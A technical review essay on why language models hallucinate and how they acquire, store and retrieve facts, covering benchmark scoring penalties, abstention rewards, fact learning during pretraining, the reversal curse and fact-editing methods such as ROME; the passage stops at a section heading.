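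This is supervised fine-tuning, so Goldberg was wrong that only reinforcement learning can teach truthfulness. Goldberg assumed that developers can't find out what a model knows, but Gekhman and colleagues did so by running the model 170 times on each question. The resulting labels become outdated as training changes what the model knows. Reinforcement learning has an advantage because it keeps testing the model during training.

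### The price of a wrong answer

Testing a model's own answers encourages it to admit ignorance only if the scoring rewards doing so. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues use a theorem about judging validity to explain errors in base models, and they argue in the same *Nature* paper that this scoring helps hallucinations survive post-training.

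Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, rates answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a score of 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", but 5 or 6 for a fair answer with some hallucinations.

The traditional remedy is to subtract L points for a wrong answer. Guessing then has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), and abstaining still scores zero. Guessing is worthwhile only if

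p − L(1 − p) > 0, so p(1 + L) > L, so p > L/(1 + L)

This threshold is called t. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Penalties of 3 and 9 raise the threshold to 75% and 90%. Giving t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, because a guess then earns p points on average and abstaining earns t.

The way a test is scored can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and didn't answer the rest. Counting only correct answers puts o4-mini ahead, although it made nearly four times as many errors. Subtracting just 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower score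 had come from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when a wrong answer costs nothing and hold back when it is expensive. In February 2026 they tested four frontier models on SimpleQA, with and without a simple check. The model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed, and if they didn't, it abstained. Without a stated penalty, the results were as follows (the error and abstention rates follow from the published scores, to within about a point):

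| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check cut errors by a third to more than two-thirds, but it also lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. All four models are from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the table is a better guide to the effect of scoring than to current error rates.

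Stating a penalty of 1 raised every model's score under that penalty, even without the check. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 got 46% right instead of 37% when told there was no penalty for wrong answers. But without the check, all four models were still far too ready to answer at stated penalties of 3 and 9. They scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

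With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. The result is a little less impressive at a penalty of zero, because there the researchers had the model pick the better of the two answers when they disagreed, instead of abstaining. The experiment tested only finished models, so it doesn't show that developers who adopt open rubrics will produce more truthful ones. It does remove one reason for rejecting methods that reduce errors.

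Web search reduces the number of questions a model has to guess at, but it can't remove the incentive to guess, because some facts, such as an unlisted birthday, are not online.

### Rewarding abstention

The same scores can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model attempts a question with probability a, and its attempts are right with probability p. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs L and abstaining earns nothing, its average reward is

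a × [p − L(1 − p)]

Training raises *a* if the bracket is positive and lowers it if the bracket is negative. For a stranger's birthday, *p* is 1/365. With no penalty, the bracket is 0.003, so training slowly pushes the model towards always naming a date. With a penalty of 1, it is −0.995, so training pushes the model strongly towards abstaining. The same question and scoring push a model that has learned the birthday towards answering, whereas a fixed set of example answers can't teach one model to abstain and the other to answer.

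Goldberg proposed a reward of this kind in 2023, with a high score for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already sometimes produces, so a model that never says "I don't know" never receives the reward for abstaining. Goldberg's solution is to start with some examples of abstaining, much as Schulman recommends, and then use reinforcement learning to adjust when the model abstains. If the penalty for errors is too harsh, the model may learn to decline questions it could have answered.

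The method also needs something to grade each answer. Human grading is slow and expensive, so Goldberg suggests training a separate model to judge whether an answer means the same as a reference answer. This works best for short questions. Schulman pointed out that long answers are rarely completely wrong (a hundred lines of code may contain a single error), which makes it hard to give them one score for truthfulness.

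### When the score rewards the wrong thing

Developers have often used human ratings instead of an answer key. Schulman acknowledged that such training relies on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Raters may lack the information to check a claim, and DeVilling argues that they may prefer a confident answer to "I don't know". Even GPT-4, used as a judge, rated Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models much as the crowd workers did.

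OpenAI's method at the time also trained a reward model to predict which of two answers raters would prefer. According to The Decoder, Schulman regarded this as a weakness, because a ranking doesn't show how much better or more correct one answer is. A small improvement in wording and the removal of a serious falsehood can both be recorded as just a win. *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023), the abstract of another talk, describes the whole process as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. In a later lecture of the RLHF Book course, Lambert says that training against a learned reward typically improves what developers care about at first and then makes it worse.

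A reader of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, models trained on examples hallucinated less than base models and less than models further trained on human ratings. Another reader replied that the second comparison holds only for the largest model, and by a small margin. The objection is weaker than it looks because the InstructGPT result concerned tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text, whereas Goldberg's argument is about answers from memory. The result still shows that training on examples need not increase every kind of hallucination.

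Training with rewards can damage a model's calibration even when the answer key is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues found such damage after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning. Suppose a model is 70% sure of X and 30% sure of Y, and these probabilities are accurate. If it samples its answers, it is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If it always says X, it is right 70% of the time, so a reward for correct answers pushes the probability of X towards 100%. The model then gives more true answers, but the frequency of an answer no longer shows how likely it is to be true. With an error penalty of 3, the best policy is always to abstain, so a user who might have wanted a good guess doesn't get one. A model trained like this has to state its uncertainty in words, and developers have to reward it for doing that accurately too.

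An answer key also passes on its writers' errors. If the key for a medical question repeats a common misconception, the model loses points for giving the correct answer. Checking answers by running a program or verifying a proof avoids this problem, but for most facts about the world, the key comes from the same kinds of written sources as the training text.

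## Do models learn facts or wordings?

Post-training mostly works with what a base model has already learned, so it matters what the model learns from next-token training. After training on the sentence "Anya Forger was born on October 2, 1996", a model may have learned a fact it can use to answer questions about Anya Forger, or it may only have learned to continue that sentence with that date. Researchers often study this with invented people, places and companies, because they can then count how often each fact appeared in training, and the model can't have learned the answer from other text.

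### What one exposure does

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted invented passages into the training text of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training data and saved copies from different stages of training. One passage described the fortieth government of Mars. Passages appeared once, ten times in the same words, or ten times in different words, with 100 training steps of 2,048 text sequences each between exposures. The researchers then tracked the probability the model assigned to key words in sentences from a passage, in paraphrases of those sentences, and in sentences that combined information from different parts of the passage.

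Each exposure raised the probability almost immediately. The probability then fell, but not all the way back, so the gains built up over the ten exposures. The gain was largest for the passage's own sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for combinations.

The forgetting followed a regular pattern. If R(t) is the share of the gain that remains t steps after its last peak, then

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log(t₂/t₁)

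where a is a constant that measures how fast the model forgets. The model loses as much between step 10 and step 100 as between step 100 and step 1,000. If each tenfold increase in steps cost a fifth of the gain, for example, 60% would remain after 100 steps, 40% after 1,000 and nothing after 100,000.

Since the gain eventually reaches zero, Chang and colleagues propose a "learnability threshold". If a fact comes up less often than this, each gain disappears before the next exposure, and the model never learns the fact however long it trains. They extrapolated the threshold from runs of about 2,000 steps and expect it to vary between facts.

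Kalai and Vempala's argument predicts errors about people the model has never read about. If the effect of a single exposure fades as it did in OLMo, a real model will also get wrong many of the birthdays it has read once.

Exact repetition produced larger gains than paraphrases did, but the model also forgot them faster, and by the end of the run the two were about level. These are the values of a for the 7-billion-parameter model, starting from a copy that had trained on 500 billion tokens:

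| Test sentences | Same words ten times | Different words ten times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the passage | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrases | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Combinations | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The difference was less consistent in a later copy of the model, which forgot combinations faster after paraphrases (0.19) than after exact repetition (0.16). Still, the general pattern may help explain why models improve when developers remove duplicate texts.

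Batch size mattered more. With 128 sequences per batch instead of 2,048, each exposure had a larger effect, but the model forgot so much faster that the estimated threshold shrank by a factor of dozens, meaning a fact would have to come up far more often for the model to learn it. A model with 7 billion parameters also gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion. But copies saved late in training gained no more than early ones, so models don't seem to learn facts faster as they train on more text. Chang and colleagues suggest that more training text helps because it repeats more facts often enough to be learned.

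Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found similar forgetting in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 210 billion tokens. When they planted the answers to test questions in its training text, four repetitions raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19. In another experiment, they measured the probability the model gave to some invented facts every 1,000 steps and adjusted how often the facts appeared in training to keep that probability on a planned path. At the end, the model still answered only 25% of questions about these facts correctly.

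### Learning to look things up

Before a model can learn facts about individuals, it has to learn where in the text to look. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the models on sentence patterns that had not appeared with that person in training, so a model could not succeed by reciting. Learning went through three phases:

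- First, the model learns how common each answer is overall. It gives every person the same probability of coming from Shanghai.
- Its performance then stays flat. This plateau lasts almost in proportion to the number of people in the training text.
- Finally, it learns which attributes belong to which person.

During the plateau, the model learns to attend to the person's name when predicting the answer. Until then, a wrong prediction mostly changes how the model processes irrelevant words. To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues imposed a trained model's attention patterns on a new model from the start, and the plateau disappeared. In separate tests, the plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, although the model then learned about the rarer people more slowly. Training on a small group first and on everyone afterwards gave better results than training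 on everyone equally throughout.

As soon as the models learned about individuals, they began to give overconfident wrong answers about people who were not in the training text. At the end of the first phase, when predicting where such a person was born, the models gave each place a probability equal to its overall frequency, which was the best they could do. In the third phase their predictions were worse, although they were still less confident about these people than about people in the training text. Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns calibrated models, so this overconfidence is an additional source of error that their argument doesn't rely on.

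Real text is messier than these biographies. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and labelled every mention of a person, place or thing they could identify, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. They then tested the largest model every 20,000 steps to see which facts it had gained and lost.

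The model both gained and lost more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones. Between two tests, it lost 5.2% even of the facts that came up more than 1,000 times, and it gained 8% of those that came up at most ten times. Some of these losses may not be real forgetting, because a fact counted as learned if the model answered at least one question about it correctly, and a small change in probabilities can change the top answer. For frequent facts, the model did better when the text named both the subject and the answer instead of using "he" or "the 47th president". Gottesman and colleagues did not rewrite the text to test whether naming causes the improvement.

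### A fact in one wording

A model can recite a fact perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and city of work. They trained a version of GPT-2 on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half.

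With a single biography per person, the model predicted the start of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Varying the biographies made a large difference:

| Training text for each person | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
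| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

A larger model didn't solve the problem, and neither did 1,350 passes through the biographies or any of the fine-tuning settings they tried.

Allen-Zhu and Li found the reason by training probes on the model's activations. When each person had one biography, a probe's accuracy at recovering the employer stayed at about 2% from the person's name until the word before the employer, where it jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned that someone with this name, birth date, university and subject works at Meta. A question supplies only the name, which isn't enough for the model to retrieve the employer. The model did better on birth dates, at 33%, because they always came straight after the name. With five shuffled biographies per person, probes could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them,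 so the model had attached the facts to the person.

Two other changes also improved the answers. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, accuracy on the other half rose to 86.6%, even with one biography each. When they varied the biographies of only some people, whom they call celebrities, the model answered more questions about everyone else correctly, so it had learned something general about how to store facts about people. This matters for real models because their training text describes many famous people in varied wordings, even though a one-off fact appears in only one.

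These results also imply a limit on what post-training can achieve. If the base model has stored a fact only as part of a recitation, training it to answer questions about other facts may not make that fact available. The view that truthfulness has to be taught by testing concerns how a model should use knowledge it can retrieve, whereas the problem here is how the model stored the fact.

Variety can also slow learning. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained tiny transformers on 100 artificial facts, each a pair of tokens embedded in up to nine of ten kinds of background sequence. The more kinds a fact appeared in, the longer the models took to learn it. But with too few kinds, some models never learned to recall the fact in a new kind of sequence, however long they trained. In short training runs, moderate variety worked best.

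### Common facts and rare ones

How often a fact appears in the training data is the most consistent influence on whether a model knows it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models of up to 176 billion parameters were more likely to answer correctly when there were more such documents, and the paper reports evidence that the relationship is causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on them from memory. Letting a model look up documents reduced the problem.

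Newer experiments control the number of exposures directly. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) planted 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and wrote many paraphrases of each. Accuracy was near chance for facts the model had not been trained on. It then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 10 exposures to 100 would help about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The questions were multiple-choice, so the test measured recognition rather than recall.

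Frequency also affects answers that the training text may not state outright. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models at many points in training which of two countries is larger, along with similar questions about films, universities and people. Early on, the models tended to name whichever one appeared more often in their training text, choosing France over Brazil, for example. Next, they favoured whichever came first or last in the question. They compared the actual values only later, and small models never reached this stage unless the researchers added enough examples of the task. The phases appeared in the same order in open models of up to 32 billion parameters, although not every model went through all of them on every task.

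The early shortcut is reasonable because larger countries tend to come up more often. When Chan and colleagues made all countries about equally common in the training text, the models relied on the shortcut less and learned the right method sooner. Even late in training, models trained with ordinary frequencies were more accurate when the right answer was the more famous country.

All of this supports Farrell and colleagues' prediction that models will be least accurate about what rarely appears in their training text. It also suggests why popular misconceptions, which appear often, are hard to dislodge.

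### How many facts fit

If models ran out of storage capacity, they might lose rare facts first. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured this capacity by training models on up to 20 million invented biographies and calculating the smallest number of bits that could encode the facts at the accuracy each model reached. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.) Models of many sizes and shapes reached a limit of about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

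Birth dates spread evenly over 90 years have about 33,000 possible values, which takes 15 bits, since 2¹⁵ = 32,768. A model with 8 billion parameters could therefore hold

8,000,000,000 × 2 / 15 ≈ 1.07 billion birth dates

if it stored nothing else. That is roughly one for every eight people alive. The true number would be lower because the model also has to store which names belong to real people. If one in a thousand possible names does, each name costs about 10 more bits (log₂ 1,000), and the total falls to about 640 million people.

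The amount of training text would become a problem before storage did. Training on each of 1.07 billion birth dates 1,000 times, in 15-token sentences, would take about 16 trillion tokens, roughly the amount Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. So a lack of repetition explains missing rare facts at least as well as a lack of space does. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters are enough for all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

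Junk in the training data can greatly reduce this capacity. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that met each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, junk lowered capacity by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a special marker in front of the useful texts reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models learned to favour the marked text without any explanation of the marker, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a web address such as wikipedia.org could serve the same purpose.

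Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, because they measured something else. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a list of 2,048. Each string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits and has no pattern to learn. They measured memorisation as the number of bits saved by using the trained model to compress the strings. Total memorisation rose with the amount of data up to a ceiling. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised that ceiling only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

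The two estimates are compatible because they measure different things. Morris and colleagues count everything a model retains about its training data, even if the model can't use it to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li count facts, and report that models can answer questions about these stored facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two figures as a range of 2 to 4 bits. It also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

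Either figure is too small for a model to keep a copy of its training text. A model with 8 billion parameters that stores 3.6 bits in each has about 0.002 bits for each token when trained on 15 trillion tokens. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then retained less about each passage and became better at predicting new text. One theory they mention is that a model with no room for separate passages has to store what the passages share.

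Models still memorise some passages word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that this becomes more common with larger models, more copies of the passage in the training text, and longer prompts. But a word-for-word match doesn't prove that the model stored the passage. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated an earlier experiment, their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences exactly, although none had appeared in that form in its training text.

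### Backwards and in translation

Varied wording lets a model go from a person's name to the facts about them, but going from a fact to the name is a separate problem, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named in *The Reversal Curse*. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their experiment, in which they fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for some celebrities and after it for others. When a prompt gave the description of someone whose name had always come first, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

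The training loss explains why this can happen. When the model trains on the sentence about Barrington, it lowers

−log p(A Journey Through Time | Daphne Barrington is the director of)

The model predicts "Daphne Barrington" only from the text before her name, which doesn't mention the film, so the training loss has no term for the probability of her name given the film.

A person who has learned the first sentence can usually work out who directed the film, so the failure suggests that models learn wordings. This inference holds only when the reversed statement follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid inverse. For example, "A dog is an animal" doesn't imply that an animal is a dog.

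*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study with artificial facts, found that the models understood inverse relations but failed at reversal because of word order. Training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy almost equal. The kind of training also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that on one reversed task, GLM, which was trained to fill in gaps, scored about 80%, while Llama, which was trained by ordinary next-token prediction, scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

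Ordinary web text states famous facts in both orders, which hides the reversal problem. But most facts are rare, and *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is why the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. The researchers trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names left intact, and the models became much better at reversing facts.

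So developers can largely fix the behaviour, but the model may still not know the fact in the usual sense. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two gap-filling methods on four sets of reversal problems. The methods worked only if training made the model predict the name itself. The model's activations also suggested that it stored the forward and reverse versions as separate entries. The analysis of activations was small, but its result fits the explanation based on the loss.

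Translation is a harder test of whether a fact is independent of its wording. Gaber and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of English and Arabic and varied how often each invented fact appeared in each language. When they tested a 360-million-parameter model in one language, an exposure to the fact in the other language counted for only 0.9% as much as an exposure in the tested language. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for English and Arabic in a 7-billion-parameter model.

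Grammar and culture can't be the whole explanation. Gaber and colleagues also made two copies of English that were identical except for their tokens, so "dog" in one copy shared nothing with "dog" in the other. No facts transferred between the copies. When matching tokens shared half of their vectors, an exposure in one copy was worth 83% of an exposure in the other. Replacing Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary before training also made an Arabic exposure worth more, but the average over both directions reached only 12.6%.

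Some facts do transfer between languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through training and found that it could recall some facts in other languages that were rare in those languages but common in English. These facts mostly involved names. In every language, however, the main influence on whether the model could recall a fact was how often the fact appeared in the training data.

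### Facts that no document states

Suppose a model trains on many separate documents, each giving the distance between the same unnamed city and a known one. No single document identifies the city, but together the distances fit only Paris. A model that learned only wordings could not say that the city is Paris, because that statement appears nowhere in the training text.

Models can infer information that their training documents only imply. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents from five tasks. The models could state the implied information without writing out any reasoning, and could use it in new kinds of problem. Fine-tuning sometimes worked even when putting the same kind of examples in the prompt did not. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that the ability improves as models do, although two models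 are too few to establish a trend.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts stated in earlier training documents to explain examples they are given later. It also describes work in which models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour, even though the training examples only showed it.

The loss may again explain why a model can identify a city that no document names, yet fail to identify a film's director when a document does name them. If the model represents the unnamed city much as it represents Paris, it can predict all the distances at once, so training rewards that solution. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of" doesn't similarly reward the model for being able to find Barrington from the film. What a model learns seems to depend on what helps it predict the text in the order in which people wrote it.

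On balance, these experiments favour the view that prediction takes more than imitation, at least for facts that appear often and in varied wording. A model that only repeated what people wrote could not answer 96.6% of questions about people for whom it had seen no questions, or infer what scattered documents imply. The view that models pass on what people say fits rare facts better, which models often miss or store in a form tied to one wording, one direction or one language.

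## Where facts are stored, and what editing them shows

Allen-Zhu and Li's probes showed that a model trained on varied biographies has a person's employer and birthplace in its activations as soon as it has processed the name. Other researchers have traced how a model gets from a name to an answer. They have also tried to change single facts by editing the weights that seem to store them, partly to test whether they had found the right weights.

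### From the Eiffel Tower to Paris

Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The subject is the Eiffel Tower, the relation is being in a city, and the answer is "Paris". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied about 1,200 prompts like this in each of two models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. They used only prompts that the model completed correctly. In their account, retrieval has three steps:

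1. Early MLP layers add information at the subject's last token. By the middle of the network, the vector at "Tower" carries many things associated with the Eiffel Tower, of which Paris is only one.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt, "of".
3. In later layers, attention at "of" reads from the vector at "Tower" and extracts the item that fits the relation.

To check the first step, Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of the words in the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers lowered that share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers instead lowered it by less than 30%.

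To test the other two steps, they stopped the last token from attending to particular earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, and blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%. The other words mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, which fits the order of the steps.

In the last step, extraction, attention selects the answer from many candidates. Just beforehand, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, out of some 50,000 tokens, and attention moved it to first place. But Geva and colleagues saw an attention layer do this in only 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, so this is the usual route but not the only one. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) adds that some attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, draw on the subject and the relation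 together, partly because information about the subject has already spread to the relation's tokens by then.

### MLP layers as memories

The first step depends on the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a typical transformer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave the standard description of how such a layer could store facts. Leaving out some constants, the layer's output for a vector x is

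MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The layer has thousands of pairs, each with a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It compares x with every key, and the function f turns negative results into zero. Each result then determines how much of the paired value the layer adds to its output. If a key gives 2 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Space Needle, the layer adds twice the value paired with that key in the first case and nothing in the second.

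Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined a model with 16 layers and 4,096 key-value pairs in each. For 160 of the keys, graduate students read the 25 training passages that matched the key best, and they found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in lower layers mostly matched surface features, such as text ending in "substitutes", while those in upper layers more often matched topics, such as television shows. In the upper layers, a value's top word was the word that followed its key's best-matching passage up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

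In these experiments, a layer's prediction usually came from a combination of key-value pairs, rather than from the separate slot for each fact that the word "memory" can suggest. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every single pair in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of these layers.

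Models also store some factual associations outside the MLP layers, in attention heads. In the 2023 experiments, Geva and colleagues found that an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer in 30% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J.

### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a fact matters with a method called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

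- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the subject is.
- In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved activation from the clean run.

The effect of that one activation is

P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

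Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP layers' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. These results agree with the first step of the retrieval account. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network store facts about a subject and retrieve them at the last token of its name.

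### Rewriting a fact

They tested this conclusion by trying to change a fact in one such layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the layer's second weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key k into a value Wk. Here, the key is the whole pattern of activity inside the layer, rather than one of the 4,096 rows described earlier. ROME takes the following steps to change the Space Needle's stored location to Paris.

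First, it finds the subject's key, k\*, by averaging the activity at the last token of "Space Needle" after 50 random snippets of text. Next, it searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". It then replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is a matrix that describes which keys are common, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* confirms that the edit does its job, because the denominator of Λ cancels:

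Ŵk\* = Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*

The added term is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column of numbers times a row of numbers, so its rows are all multiples of the same row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to identify the edited layer.

For any other key k, the output changes by Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and k\* has length 1, this equals

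(k\* · k)(v\* − Wk\*)

A key at right angles to k\* therefore keeps its old value, and if a key's dot product with k\* is 0.1, its value changes a tenth as much as the value for k\* does. The edit is most likely to accidentally change facts about subjects similar to the edited one.

Meng and colleagues built a set of 21,919 false facts, called CounterFact, to measure this. These are results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them:

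| | Unedited | Ordinary fine-tuning | ROME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers the new answer | 22.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Prefers it when the prompt is reworded | 24.7% | 87.9% | 96.4% |
| Still prefers the right answer for similar subjects | 78.1% | 40.4% | 75.4% |

The edits also affected free writing. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, the model wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit. (That was already slightly wrong.)

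A ROME edit works in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so each needs its own edit. The reversal curse shows the same asymmetry. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads the change over several layers and can edit many facts at once.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

ROME's success seemed to confirm that facts were stored where causal tracing had located them. If so, editing a fact should work best in the layer where tracing locates it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew.

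Tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but the edits worked anyway. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

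ROME scored above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in its scores for tracing to explain. But the result also held for methods and goals with more room for failure. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where information about the answer passes through the network in a normal run, while editing shows where a change can override that information. Each layer adds to a running vector, so a large enough addition in one layer might outweigh what several others contribute. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer held the original fact. Hase and colleagues doubt that tracing helps in choosing which layer to edit, but they don't dismiss the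 method, which had correctly identified the subject's last token as the best position to edit.

Edited models also tend to fail when they have to use an edited fact rather than just state it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which edits did not carry over to related facts and sometimes distorted unrelated ones.

### One mask for many edits

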